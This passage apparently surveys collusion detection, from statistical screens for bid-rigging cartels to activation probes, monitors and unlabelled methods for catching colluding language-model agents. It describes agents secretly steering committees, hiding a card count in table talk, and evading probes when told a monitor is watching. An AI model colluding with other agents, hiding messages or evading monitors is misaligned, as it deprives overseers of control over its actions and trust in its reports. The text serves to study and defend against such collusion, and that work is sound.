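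Wallimann, Imhof and Huber (2020), in *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels*, examine every subgroup of three or four bids in an auction. Six bids form 20 subgroups of three and 15 of four. In the example, the subgroup of four with the closest bids is the cartel itself, with a spread of 2.1%. For each subgroup, they calculate up to nine statistics, including the spread, the lopsidedness of the bids and the gap between the two lowest. They then take the mean, median, minimum and maximum of each statistic over all the subgroups. A random forest uses these numbers to classify the auction by a majority vote of 1,000 decision trees. They trained the forest on 75% of the auctions, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

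Wallimann and colleagues first used data from the canton of Ticino, where a cartel of all the road builders rigged every public contract from 1999 to 2005 and raised prices by about 30%. They added up to five artificial outsiders to each rigged auction, whose bids were based on bids made after the cartel ended. Without outsiders, the method classified 83% of auctions correctly, about the same as a random forest that used only statistics on all the bids together. With five outsiders, it classified 86% correctly, compared with 76% for the simpler forest and 50% for an older method with fixed limits.

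Oddly, the cartel was easier to detect with five outsiders than with none, possibly because the outsiders raised the average number of bids from about 6.5 to 11.5, while the honest auctions still had about 6.7. More bids form more subgroups, so the closest subgroup tends to be closer even if everyone is honest. The forest may therefore have been partly classifying auctions by size. A fairer test would compare auctions with the same number of bids.

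The second dataset contains real outsiders. It comes from two cartels in See-Gaster and Graubünden that usually included all the bidders but sometimes faced competition. It covers 310 auctions with only cartel members, 287 with some outsiders, and 2,398 competitive ones, of which Wallimann and colleagues used those from after the cartels had collapsed. These are the shares of auctions that the methods classified correctly:

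| Cartel members in each rigged auction | Average share of cartel members | Statistics on all bids only | With subgroups | With subgroups, number of bids and contract value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 | 71% | 61% | 65% | 67% |
| At least 3 | 75% | 65% | 68% | 71% |
| At least 4 | 79% | 71% | 75% | 76% |
| At least 5 | 83% | 74% | 80% | 81% |
| At least 6 | 88% | 77% | 82% | 84% |
| All bidders | 100% | 83% | 82% | 83% |

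The subgroups improved accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points when outsiders were present but made no real difference otherwise. Auction size may again explain part of this, because an auction with at least six cartel members and an outsider has seven or more bids, while a competitive one in the data can have as few as four. In the last column, the number of bids was the most important predictor in the three samples with at least four, five or six cartel members.

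In See-Gaster, cartel members sometimes agreed to compete for a contract because too many other firms were interested. Wallimann and colleagues suggest this as a reason why accuracy fell as the share of outsiders grew. Accuracy had not fallen in this way with the artificial outsiders in Ticino.

The error rates are too high for the method to prove collusion by itself. In the sample with at least two cartel members, the version with subgroups caught 68% of the rigged auctions but also flagged 38% of the honest ones. If 5% of all auctions were rigged, only about one flag in 12 would be correct. The method also classifies whole auctions and doesn't name the firms involved. An investigator could, however, find which subgroup produced the most extreme values and check whether the same firms keep appearing.

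An earlier statistical screen did lead investigators to the See-Gaster cartel. In 2013, the Swiss competition commission opened an investigation into six firms, mainly because of the screen, which covered bids from 2004 to 2010. Six months later, the commission added two firms that the screen had missed. One had never bid in the auctions it covered, and the other was so small that it had taken part in too few suspicious auctions to stand out. The commission fined the cartel's members more than 5 million Swiss francs in 2016.

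## What can be detected when the players are language-model agents?

An operator whose players are language-model agents can have much more evidence than the Swiss investigators, who had little besides the bids. These agents receive their instructions as text, discuss their plans in ordinary language and then act. The operator can usually log the public discussion. An operator who also runs the model can record its activations, which have no counterpart in the data that poker sites have on human players. Activations are the thousands of numbers that each layer of the model computes as it processes a piece of text.

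Even so, the text alone may not reveal that agents are coordinating.

### Regret against the best team outcome

*Colosseum* audits agents that are supposed to work as a team. Each agent makes choices, such as which task to take on, and the team's reward is a sum of smaller rewards that each depend on a few of those choices. This is called a distributed constraint optimisation problem. The agents talk for several rounds and then choose. A group of agents within the team is colluding if its members coordinate on another aim at the expense of the team's.

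Let F(x) be the team's reward when the agents make the joint choice x, and let x* be the best joint choice. The team's regret is

F(x*) − F(x).

A group is "Δ-collusive" if its choices make this at least Δ. Even honest real agents rarely find the best joint choice, so the audit can instead use the result they reach without collusion as the reference. The audits of pricing programs, by contrast, measure the regret of a single seller.

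Suppose the best division of tasks is worth 10 points and the team earns 7. The team's regret is 3, but this doesn't show who benefited. *Colosseum* also calculates how much more each agent could have earned by changing only its own choice. Suppose two suspects could each have earned 0.5 points more, while the other agents could have earned 2 points more on average. The suspects then have a "coalition advantage" of 1.5, meaning they came that much closer to their own best result than the others did.

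To compare actions with words, a separate language model reads the conversations and rates the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5. The main experiment gave two agents a private channel and measured what changed compared with a team that had only a public one. In one version the two agents had ordinary instructions. In the other, their instructions were to maximise their own joint reward. The results for 19 models were:

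| Version | Coalition advantage increased | Judge's rating rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Private channel, ordinary instructions | 11 models | 2 models |
| Private channel, instructions to favour themselves | 15 models | 15 models |

*Colosseum* describes the first row as "unprompted collusion", but the count of 11 is weak evidence for it. If the channel had no effect, and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more of the 19 would rise about a third of the time, and 15 or more about 1% of the time. The private channel also gave the two agents more room to communicate, which might have helped them make better choices even if they had no wish to harm the team. The paper acknowledges that it cannot fully separate this effect from the effect of secrecy.

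The models whose agents gained the most were not the ones whose conversations looked the most collusive. Across the 19 models, the correlation between the change in gains and the change in how collusive the conversations looked was −0.24 with ordinary instructions and −0.14 with collusive ones, neither clearly different from zero. Some agents planned to collude but then often chose ordinary actions, which the paper calls "collusion on paper". Others gained an advantage while their messages looked innocent. An operator who checked only the messages or only the actions would therefore miss some of these cases.

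The team's regret can also miss collusion that leaves the team's total reward unchanged. In a simulated hospital, some groups were instructed to favour themselves, in some cases without lowering the team's reward. When a group included the agent controlling shared resources, the team's regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as for honest teams. Coalition advantage was more informative because it was usually positive for these groups. Groups without this agent did worse for themselves, and the paper recommends watching agents in powerful positions more closely.

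A more basic limitation of coalition advantage is that the auditor has to know who belongs to the group. The auditor also needs a task with explicit rewards that can be divided among the agents. The measure therefore suits a test before deployment better than a search for unknown colluders in an ordinary office workflow.

### A probe for every agent

Rose and colleagues' framework, HELIOS, does not need rewards because it examines the agents' internals. The monitor has one sensor per agent, which can be a program that reads messages but is a probe in the main experiments. The monitor scores each agent, combines the scores into one number for the group, and raises an alarm if that number passes a threshold.

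They test this on NARCBench, a benchmark that they built for the purpose. Its core consists of 50 committee scenarios from 17 fields, including medicine, finance, law and cybersecurity. In each, four agents discuss a case and vote for one of two options. Each scenario has two versions:

- In the collusion version, two agents have private instructions to steer the committee towards a particular option without revealing that they are working together. They can talk in a private channel before the public discussion.
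- In the control version, all four agents have honest instructions.

Not every agent follows an instruction to collude. Rose and colleagues checked the transcript and the votes from each collusion run, and kept the run only if both colluders coordinated and carried out the plan.

To train the probe, they recorded each agent's activations at the end of its public messages, in five layers near the middle of the model, and averaged them over three rounds. For each layer, they used logistic regression to find the weights that best separate colluders from honest agents. An agent's score is the weighted sum of its activations, after rescaling. They trained the probe on 16 of the 17 fields and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until they had tested it on every field.

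Suppose the four agents score 2.4, 1.8, 0.1 and −0.3. Rose and colleagues compare five ways to judge the group:

- **Peak Suspicion** takes the highest score, 2.4.
- **Deception Split** subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, which gives 2.1 − (−0.1) = 2.2.
- **Asymmetry Probe** gives a second classifier the Deception Split along with the variance, range and mean of the scores.
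- **Sorted Concatenation** puts the agents in order of suspicion, joins their full activations into one long list, and trains a classifier on it.
- **Activation Alignment** ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are, averaged over all six pairs.

Peak Suspicion and Deception Split are both generalised likelihood-ratio tests if the scores are independent and normally distributed. Deception Split also relies on knowing that there are two colluders.

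In the committee results, all four methods that used the probe's scores had an AUROC of 1.00 on every model (Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-R1-32B and GPT-OSS-20B), so these results can't show which of the four is best. Activation Alignment, which doesn't use the probe's scores, ranged from 0.91 to 1.00.

It is also unclear what the probe has learned. The colluders' instructions differ from everyone else's, and an agent's instructions affect its activations, so a probe might pick up those differences. To guard against this, Rose and colleagues varied the agents' names, the style of the instructions and the labels of the options. They also trained a probe to separate two random groups of honest agents, and it scored near chance, as it should. But this check can't rule out that the main probe recognises the instruction to collude, since no honest agent had received it.

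### Colluders and refusers

Mohsin and Rahman tested this directly by adding agents who receive the secret instruction but refuse to follow it. They reused the 50 committee scenarios with groups of three to eight agents, all played by Qwen3-14B. Each group held four rounds of discussion and then voted. Anywhere from one agent to all but one received the instruction, at the start of the first, second or third round.

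Their main test set contains 1,000 attempts at collusion, of which 412 succeeded, and 1,900 discussions without collusion. In 700 of these 1,900, nobody had any special instructions. The others are hard negatives, honest cases that resemble collusion in some way:

- Refusers have the same instruction and the same invitation to a private channel as the colluders. One more sentence tells them that they have decided not to take part, and they then decline in private.
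- Honest coordinators also have private instructions and a private channel, but for a legitimate purpose, such as making sure that the committee overlooks no evidence.
- Some agents openly prefer the option that colluders would push for. In other discussions, the chair publicly favours it because of costs.

Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe on their own data using the published recipe, with colluders as one class and honest members of the same committees as the other. The probe could not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46, about what random guessing would give) and did only slightly better at distinguishing colluders from honest coordinators (0.60). The recipe's training data includes no agents that have the instruction but don't collude, so the probe isn't trained to distinguish having the instruction from colluding.

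A second published detector, AcMAS, had the same problem. It flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. Its code was not public, so Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt the detection step from a description of it. Their version flagged 88% of colluders, but also 85% of refusers and 76% of honest coordinators. It flagged only 19% of agents without special instructions, so it would have looked quite good in a test without refusers.

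The usual comparison is between colluders and agents without special instructions. A classifier that used only message length, speaking order, the number of messages and committee size reached an AUROC of 0.88 in this comparison, but only 0.54 when distinguishing colluders from refusers. A high score in the usual comparison is therefore weak evidence that a detector has found anything specific to collusion.

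### What happens without the instruction

The obvious remedy is to include refusers and other hard negatives in the training data. Mohsin and Rahman trained such a probe, and it separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 1.00. Before the vote, it caught 86% of all attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, while the probe from the published recipe caught 6%.

This does not solve the problem, because the refusers' instructions still contain one sentence, about refusing, that the colluders' do not. A probe can separate the two groups by checking for that sentence and for the instruction to collude, without detecting anything about the agent's own decision.

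To find out, Mohsin and Rahman removed the secret instruction and the private messages from the record and ran the same public messages through the model again. The colluders and refusers now had the same kind of context as an honest agent and differed only in what they had written. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. In three further tests, it also started at about 1.00 but fell less, to 0.75 in a code-review task, 0.77 with Qwen3-32B and 0.80 with Mistral-Small-24B.

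Part of the drop may have occurred because removing the instruction gives the probe inputs unlike its training data. But the probe also flagged 59% of discussions in which the colluders never acted on their instruction, meaning they made no private deal and did not vote for their assigned option. It flagged 90% of discussions in which the colluders acted and 5% of those with refusers. The instruction therefore seems to explain most, but not all, of the probe's success.

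An operator who wrote all the instructions himself doesn't need the probe, because he can read them. But an operator may not see an instruction that an attacker has slipped into an agent's input, and a probe that detects it would then be useful. It would still flag agents as colluding if they received the instruction and ignored it, unless their context made the refusal explicit.

### Votes and public arguments

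Mohsin and Rahman found two other ways to overestimate a detector. One is to test it after the vote. They count an attempt as successful if every colluder votes for the assigned option, so the votes contain the answer. A rule that flags a discussion if anyone voted for that option has an AUROC of 0.990 for successful collusion. Before the vote, the rule has no votes to check and catches no attempts. Language models that judged the public conversation also had a higher AUROC after the vote (0.97) than before it (0.67).

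According to Mohsin and Rahman, NARCBench also scores its committee discussions after the vote. Rose and colleagues describe averaging the activations over three rounds of public messages and collecting the final outputs afterwards, so it's unclear how much the votes could have helped their probe. In any case, they kept only successful runs, so their test can't show whether an operator would catch failed attempts, which he also wants to catch.

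The other problem concerns comparisons between probes and detectors that read text. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the assigned option in public before the vote. To measure how much evidence the public record contained, Mohsin and Rahman built a classifier that was given only the option each agent had argued for in each round. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 5% of the attempts. Detectors that could also use tone and wording caught no more than 25%.

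The gap between 25% and 86% can arise even if the text detectors are well designed, because the public record often contains little evidence of collusion and the probe, unlike the text detectors, has indirect access to the secret instruction. Most of the attempts without public arguments also failed, so missing them does less harm than one might infer from the 57% figure.

### Is the decision still readable?

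A fairer test of whether activations contain a decision is to give every agent the same instruction and let it choose. Mohsin and Rahman did this in 900 discussions by adding a sentence that left the choice to the agent. In 1,802 cases the agent joined in, and in 560 it refused. They then trained a "decision probe" to separate the two groups. The probe could not rely on the instructions, because they were the same in both.

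They also tested a collusive goal that appeared in no instruction but was trained into the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on the replies of colluders who had acted, with the secret instruction removed, and a control copy on the replies of honest coordinators. Both copies then took part in ten new scenarios with the same honest instructions. In a pilot, agents using the first copy voted for the unsupported option 96% of the time, and agents using the control copy never did.

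The AUROCs for both tests are below. The "hard-negative probe" is the one that Mohsin and Rahman trained with refusers and other honest lookalikes.

| Comparison | Hard-negative probe | Decision probe |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers, instruction present | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, instruction removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents free to choose: joiners and refusers | 0.86 | 0.98 |
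| Goal trained into the weights and honest fine-tuning | 0.995 | 0.928 |

The decision probe scored 0.73 without the instruction, so the activations carry some information about the decision, or at least about what an agent writes once it has decided. But the probe is a poor alarm. At a 1% false-alarm rate, its best version caught 45% of attempts. If one discussion in 100 involved collusion, 10,000 discussions would produce about 45 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Adding more examples of joiners hardly helped. The probe's worst false alarms came from honest coordinators, which suggests that it partly detects private agreements, whatever they are about.

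The result of 0.995 rules out the simplest objection, that the hard-negative probe responds only to an instruction in the context. The public messages don't fully explain the result either. A word-based text classifier reached only 0.81 on the same agents, even though it had the advantage of training on those discussions. The probe also reached 0.99 when Mohsin and Rahman used only public messages from before any colluder had argued for the group's option.

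But the probe may have detected a trace of the colluders' writing style in the weights rather than the goal itself. The test also covered only ten scenarios, and the agents voted openly for the wrong option. At the threshold set in the earlier experiments, the hard-negative probe flagged every discussion with the trained-in goal, but also 21% of those with the honestly fine-tuned copy. The decision probe flagged no discussions with the honest copy, but only 14% of those with the trained-in goal. Both probes rank the agents well, but an operator would have to set a new threshold before using either.

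Mohsin and Rahman conclude, as an interpretation and not a proven result, that the probes mostly detect an active collusive goal that the agent has not refused, wherever the goal came from. One experiment gives this some support. When they erased the pattern used by the probe from the colluders' activations, the colluders succeeded in 26% of attempts instead of 41%, while erasing a random pattern gave a rate of 43%. Adding the probe's pattern to refusers' activations did not make them collude, so the pattern seems to contribute to collusion but not to be enough to cause it.

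### A live monitor for groups of any size

Rose and colleagues score a discussion after it has finished, and Deception Split assumes two colluders. The live monitor that Mohsin and Rahman built allows for any number from one to all but one. After each round, the probe scores every agent, and the monitor combines the scores in one of three ways:

- It takes the highest score.
- It scans for the group whose average score stands out most from everyone else's.
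- It adds up the evidence against each agent whose score looks more like a colluder's than an honest agent's. If the logarithms of the agents' likelihood ratios are 2, 1.5, −1 and −3, the total is 3.5 and the first two agents are the suspects.

With the hard-negative probe and a 1% false-alarm rate, these methods caught 86%, 76% and 85% of attempts, respectively, by the end of the discussion. For groups of two to seven colluders, the highest score and the sum of evidence caught 82% to 95% of attempts, depending on group size, and a lone colluder was hardest to detect.

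The scan was the best method for naming suspects. Mohsin and Rahman measured the overlap between the suspected group and the true group by dividing the number of agents in both by the number in either. If A and B collude and the monitor names A, B and C, the overlap is 2/3. Before the vote, the scan had an overlap of 1.00, compared with 0.92 for the sum of evidence and 0.56 for a text classifier. This is impressive for a method that isn't given the group's size, but the test was easy in one respect, because the probe reacts strongly to the secret instruction and the scan mostly had to pick out the agents that had received it.

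Used as a live alarm, the highest score in the latest round caught 93% of attempts during the discussion, with false alarms in 0.8% of honest cases. The alarm usually went off in the same round the instruction arrived, as would be expected if it were responding to the instruction. This result does not show how quickly the monitor would detect agents who gradually reached an agreement on their own.

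Honest agents with private instructions scored higher than expected when their wording was not in the probe's training data, so a threshold based on wordings from the training data gave too many false alarms. Mohsin and Rahman fixed this by setting the threshold on discussions that used a wording left out of training. The actual false-alarm rate then matched the intended 1.0%, and the monitor caught 86% of attempts.

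The monitor also caught fewer colluders when they knew about it. Using the sum of evidence, it caught 87% of attempts when the agents had no warning, 71% when they were warned that a monitor was reading their activations, and 55% when the colluders were also told to avoid detection. The warning lowered the monitor's scores for all agents, so false alarms became very rare, and a lower threshold would recover many of the missed cases. But these colluders were only prompted to evade the monitor, and agents trained against it might evade it much better.

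### Detection without labelled examples

All these probes learn from examples of known colluders, which an operator may not have. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* introduces J-PACT (Jacobian Pair Contrast), which needs no such examples. It looks for pairs of agents whose activations share something that the other agents' activations lack.

J-PACT relies on the Jacobian lens, a tool that Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. The lens estimates how a pattern of activations in one layer affects the words that the model is disposed to produce later. This makes it possible to describe an agent's activations approximately as a weighted list of at most 25 words. The words need not appear in anything the agent writes. J-PACT then works as follows:

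1. For each agent, list the words after each public message and turn the weights into shares that add up to 1.
2. For each word and each pair of agents i and j, calculate √(zᵢzⱼ), where zᵢ and zⱼ are the two agents' shares. This is high only if both shares are high.
3. Subtract the average of the same measure between each member of the pair and each outsider. If the result is negative, count it as zero.
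4. Average the results over layers, rounds and the words that the two agents shared more with each other than with outsiders.
5. Use the highest-scoring pair as the suspects, and its score as the score for the whole discussion.

Suppose the word "mislead" has a share of 0.16 for agents A and B and 0.01 for C and D. The measure is 0.16 between A and B, and √(0.16 × 0.01) = 0.04 between either of them and C or D. The pair A and B therefore gets 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12 for this word. A word that has the same share for all four agents adds nothing, so the topic of the discussion cancels out.

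The comparison makes sense only if all the agents run on the same model and have the same role. Activations from different models aren't comparable. If two agents review code while the other two write it, the reviewers will have more in common with each other even if nobody colludes. J-PACT performed close to chance on tasks where the agents had different roles.

On the NARCBench committees, where the agents have the same role, J-PACT had an average AUROC of 0.921 across four models, compared with 0.993 for probes trained on labelled examples. The results ranged from 0.838 for GPT-OSS-20B to 0.992 for Llama-3.3-70B. The average rose with more conversation, from 0.78 after one round to 0.90 after two and 0.92 after three.

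When J-PACT flagged a committee, it usually could not identify which of two pairs was colluding. With four agents, the outsiders for A and B are C and D, and the outsiders for C and D are A and B. J-PACT therefore subtracts the same four comparisons (A with C, A with D, B with C and B with D) from both pairs' scores. If A and B share thoughts of misleading the committee, C and D may share thoughts of judging the case honestly, which A and B lack. Both pairs then stand out, and the formula has no term that distinguishes the colluding pair from the honest one.

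The paper therefore counts an answer as correct if J-PACT names either the colluding pair or the other two agents. By this standard, J-PACT was right in 99% of the flagged collusion runs, while a random choice among the six pairs would be right in 33%. An investigator still has to decide which pair colluded, for example by looking at the words each pair shares. A fifth agent should reduce the ambiguity, because any two of the three honest agents would then have an honest outsider who shares their thoughts, but the experiments covered only groups of four.

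The words themselves seem to help somewhat in detecting collusion. In a separate analysis of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 86 of 100 colluders had words related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse among their strongest just before they replied, compared with 33 when the same agents had honest instructions. In 35 of 50 collusion runs, the colluding pair shared at least one of these words that neither honest agent had. The same was true of some pair in only 4 of 50 control runs. These figures probably overstate how well the words reveal collusion, because the researchers chose them from words that were unusually common among the same colluders.

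J-PACT uses no labels, but it still has the problem that Mohsin and Rahman found. In the committee runs, only the colluding pair shares a secret instruction, so J-PACT may be detecting the shared instruction rather than a decision to collude. Two honest agents privately asked to double-check the evidence might stand out in the same way. The tests of J-PACT didn't include such pairs, or pairs that were told to collude but refused.

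## How well does a detector work in a game it was not built for?

J-PACT did well on committees and close to chance on tasks where the agents had different roles, so a change of task can be enough to defeat a detector. An operator who moves a detector to a new game may want to reuse three parts of it:

- the formula, such as mutual information or a collusion table
- the trained classifier, meaning the weights or decision trees that a program has learned from examples
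- the alarm threshold.

The parts of a detector can fail separately in a new game. For example, a classifier may still rank collusive games above honest ones, while the old threshold flags half the honest games.

### Formulas

Researchers have tried the most general formulas in very few games. Bonjour and colleagues used the same mutual information formula in Rock Paper Scissors and poker, but for poker an investigator has to work out separately which earlier moves and cards honest players would react to. Mazrooei and colleagues tested collusion tables in one small poker game, and any other game would need a new value function.

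Auctions provide better evidence that a formula can carry over. Economists look for cartels using simple statistics of the bids, which they can calculate for any auction without rebuilding anything. Huber, Imhof and Ishii (2022), in *Transnational machine learning with screens for flagging bid-rigging cartels*, took statistics developed for Swiss cartels and applied them to a builders' cartel in the Japanese prefecture of Okinawa. Two of these statistics are:

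- the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the bids divided by their average
- the normalised distance, which is the gap between the two lowest bids divided by the average gap between neighbouring bids.

If the bids are 100, 106, 107 and 108, the two lowest are 6 apart and neighbouring bids are 8/3 apart on average, so the normalised distance is 2.25. Rigging tends to raise this figure because the losers bid well above the chosen winner but have no reason to space out their own bids. Rigging also tends to lower the coefficient of variation because the cartel keeps its bids in a narrow range near the highest price the buyer will accept.

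Both statistics changed as expected for the top-ranked contracts in Okinawa:

| Median | Before the cartel investigation (48 auctions) | After the law and the auction rules changed (57 auctions) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation | 0.42% | 5.22% |
| Normalised distance | 4.42 | 0.28 |

*Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* (Imhof, Viklund and Huber, 2025) compared 13 markets in seven countries and found that rigging moved statistics on the pattern of bids in the same direction in 12 of them. The exception was a milk market in the United States, where rigging did not seem to change the pattern much, so the statistics there contain little evidence of collusion.

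The size of the effect and the normal level of each statistic also varied between markets, even within one country. This matters little to an investigator who compares a market with its own past, but it can cause errors in a classifier trained on other markets.

### Classifiers that cross a border

Huber and colleagues had records of 17,724 bids in 1,404 auctions in Okinawa from April 2003 to March 2007. The Japan Fair Trade Commission began its investigation in June 2005 and punished 152 firms in March 2006. It found that the cartel had rigged 94% of the top-ranked civil engineering contracts and 98% of the top-ranked building contracts. The firms first agreed on a winner and a price, and then each of the other firms worked out its own higher bid.

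Auctions involving the punished firms counted as rigged if they took place before the investigation and as honest if they took place after the punishment. The two classifiers were a random forest and an ensemble, which took a weighted average of six algorithms, including a random forest and a neural network. They used statistics on how widely the bids were spread, how lopsided they were and how evenly they filled their range. Some versions also used the number of bids and the contract's value.

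| Training and testing | Auctions classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Both in Okinawa, either classifier | 88–97% |
| One country to the other, ensemble | 82–87% |
| One country to the other, ensemble with centred statistics | 85–90% |

The random forest did much worse than the ensemble in cross-border tests, and Huber and colleagues call its accuracy unacceptably low. The ensemble's accuracy also became uneven, differing by about 20 percentage points between rigged and honest auctions in some tests.

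The likely cause was a difference in the rules. The Okinawa government rejected any bid above its reserve price, the most it would pay. Until January 2006, it announced this price before each auction. In later auctions, which include all the honest ones, it kept the price secret but announced its engineers' cost estimate, which was usually slightly higher. Honest bidders therefore still knew roughly where the limit was. Their bids were closer together than honest bids in Switzerland, which had no such announcements, so a classifier trained on Swiss data mistook honest Okinawa auctions for rigged ones.

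Centring the statistics corrected most of this. Suppose the coefficient of variation is typically 3% in rigged Swiss auctions and 9% in honest ones, but 1% and 5% in Okinawa. A classifier trained on Swiss auctions might put its cut-off at 6%, which would make a typical honest auction in Okinawa look rigged. Centring subtracts each place's average, which is 6% for Switzerland and 3% for Okinawa if half the auctions in each are rigged. The Swiss figures become −3 and +3, the Okinawan figures become −2 and +2, and a cut-off of zero works in both places. With centred statistics, the ensemble was about equally accurate on rigged and honest auctions.

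An operator can centre the statistics without knowing which auctions are rigged, so the repair is easy to apply. But it works in the example because both markets contain a mixture of honest and rigged auctions. If nobody in the new market colluded, centring would still place about half of its auctions below zero, in the range the classifier associates with rigged auctions. Both countries' test data included a cartel, so the 85–90% accuracy does not measure how well the classifier would work in an honest market.

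The higher accuracy within Okinawa may also be partly due to a change in the bidding rules. In January 2006, the government raised the number of firms it usually invited to bid for a top-ranked contract from 14 to 21 and stopped announcing their names. All the rigged auctions came before this change and all the honest ones after it, so a classifier trained there could be separating the auctions partly by their rules. A cross-border test is less exposed to this problem, so it may be better evidence despite its lower score.

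### More markets

Imhof and colleagues tried to improve transfer by letting auctions inform each other. Their method treats each auction as a point in a network and links auctions that had many of the same bidders. The strength of a link depends on two things:

- The overlap between the bidders is the number of firms in both auctions divided by the number in either. If A, B, C and D bid in one auction and A, B, C and E in the other, the overlap is 3/5.
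- A time factor shrinks the link as the auctions get further apart.

A neural network then classifies each auction from its own bid statistics and those of the auctions linked to it. If one auction in a long run of rigged ones happens to look honest, the statistics from the linked auctions can help the network classify it correctly.

In eight markets in Switzerland and Okinawa, the best version classified an average of 91% of auctions correctly in markets it had not trained on. When the researchers added markets from Brazil, Finland and Sweden, the average fell to 84%, still 10 percentage points better than the ensemble. The method did poorly on the milk market, as expected from the bids there.

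Researchers also tested the detector on road contracts in California, where no court has found a cartel. It classified 94–99% of these auctions as competitive, and an earlier study also found no evidence of collusion there. If none of the auctions were rigged, the false-alarm rate was 1–6%. This is useful evidence because most of the other tests used markets with a known cartel.

*Public procurement cartels* (2026) reports a similar loss of accuracy. A random forest was right 97% of the time when the researchers trained and tested it on one cartel, but only 70–84% of the time across cartel types and countries.

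### From committees to blackjack

Rose and colleagues trained their probes on language-model agents in NARCBench's committee discussions and applied them without further training to agents in two other sets of tasks.

One set has six types of task. Depending on the type, colluders sabotage a code review, sabotage the automated pipeline that releases software, inflate a share price, plant false material in a knowledge base, slant policy research or slant the news. Each type has six versions, and each version runs once with collusion and once without, which makes 72 runs.

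The other set uses blackjack, a card game in which players bet against the dealer and should bet more when the remaining cards favour them. One colluder keeps track of the cards and hides the count in ordinary table talk. Its partner decodes the message and adjusts its bets. Two honest agents play at the same table. The set contains 20 collusive sessions, each with a new code that the agents invented, and 20 honest ones.

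These are the AUROCs, with the six task types averaged:

| Model and task | Sorted Concatenation | Activation Alignment | Peak Suspicion | Deception Split | Asymmetry Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, six types | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-32B, blackjack | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, six types | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, blackjack | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
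| DeepSeek-R1-32B, six types | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, blackjack | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, three types | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, blackjack | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

GPT-OSS-20B has only three task types because every attempt at collusion in the others ended in a refusal or failed the researchers' check.

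On blackjack, the best method for each model reached 0.99 or 1.00, even though the task was designed to hide collusion from anyone reading the messages. Claude Sonnet, a language model that judged the transcripts, caught only 11 of the 20 collusive sessions, even after seeing examples from the probes' training data.

But no statistic was best everywhere, and an operator has to choose one before knowing which will work best. The committee results would have been a poor guide, because on GPT-OSS-20B, Activation Alignment had the lowest AUROC of the five statistics on committees but was the only one that worked well on blackjack. Choosing the statistic with the highest average on the six task types would have worked better, since for every model that statistic also scored at least 0.99 on blackjack.

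The averages also hide large differences between task types. With Qwen3-32B, Peak Suspicion had an AUROC of 1.00 on code review but 0.32 on the software pipeline. With GPT-OSS-20B, it scored 0.12 on policy research, so it usually ranked honest runs as more suspicious than collusive ones. Reversing the score would give 0.88, but an operator would need labelled examples from the new task to know to do this. These extremes are uncertain because each task type has at most six collusive and six honest runs, which give at most 36 pairs to compare.

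Adding players made transfer harder. In a separate test of Qwen3-32B with eight agents instead of four, the best AUROC on the six task types was 0.64 with two colluders, 0.71 with three and 0.74 with four. Every method still scored at least 0.99 on blackjack.

In all these tests, the colluders had secret instructions and the honest agents did not, so the detectors may work in new games partly by recognising such instructions.

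### Collusion without an instruction

To remove that explanation, Rose and colleagues used a setting designed by Shi, Zhang and Yang in which nobody tells the agents to collude. Two agents must accept or reject each other's work, but a bug limits message length, so neither can send enough for the other to check it properly. Sometimes an agent accepts work that it couldn't properly check.

There were 480 rounds, and in 229 of them at least one agent colluded in this sense. The probes, again trained only on committees, had these AUROCs:

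| Statistic | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Sorted Concatenation | 0.73 |
| Activation Alignment | 0.64 |
| Deception Split | 0.51 |
| Asymmetry Probe | 0.50 |
| Peak Suspicion | 0.49 |

Three of the five detectors did no better than chance. Reading the agents' explanations would hardly have helped, because another language model found open reasoning about collusion in only 2 of the 229 collusive episodes.

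The other 227 may not have been collusion at all. An agent that approves work it cannot check may be doing its partner a favour, or it may just be careless, and Rose and colleagues leave this question open. They also count a round as collusive when only one agent misbehaves, although their own definition requires a group of at least two. The weak results could therefore mean that the probes miss spontaneous collusion or that many of the labels are wrong.

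Mohsin and Rahman tested their own probe on episodes that Shi, Zhang and Yang released. The agents in these episodes discussed their collusion openly, so the labels are easier to believe. The probe still did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.50, while a simple classifier that counted words reached 0.89.

### Alarm thresholds

A high AUROC in a new game does not mean the old threshold still works. Suppose honest games score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and collusive games score 6, 7, 8 and 9. An operator who flags anything above 5 flags every collusive game and no honest ones.

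In a new game, all the scores are 3 points lower. Honest games score −2 to 1, and collusive games score 3, 4, 5 and 6. Every collusive game still scores higher than every honest one, so the AUROC is still 1, but with the same threshold the operator catches only one collusive game in four. If the scores had risen by 3 instead, the AUROC would still be 1, but the operator would flag two of the four honest games.

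Mohsin and Rahman found that rewording the agents' instructions was enough to cause such a shift. They set their threshold with a rule that guarantees a target false-alarm rate if new honest games resemble the earlier ones. With 199 earlier honest games and a target of 1%, the threshold is the second-highest score. Under that condition, the next honest game is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, and only the top two are above the threshold, so its chance of raising an alarm is 2/200, or 1%.

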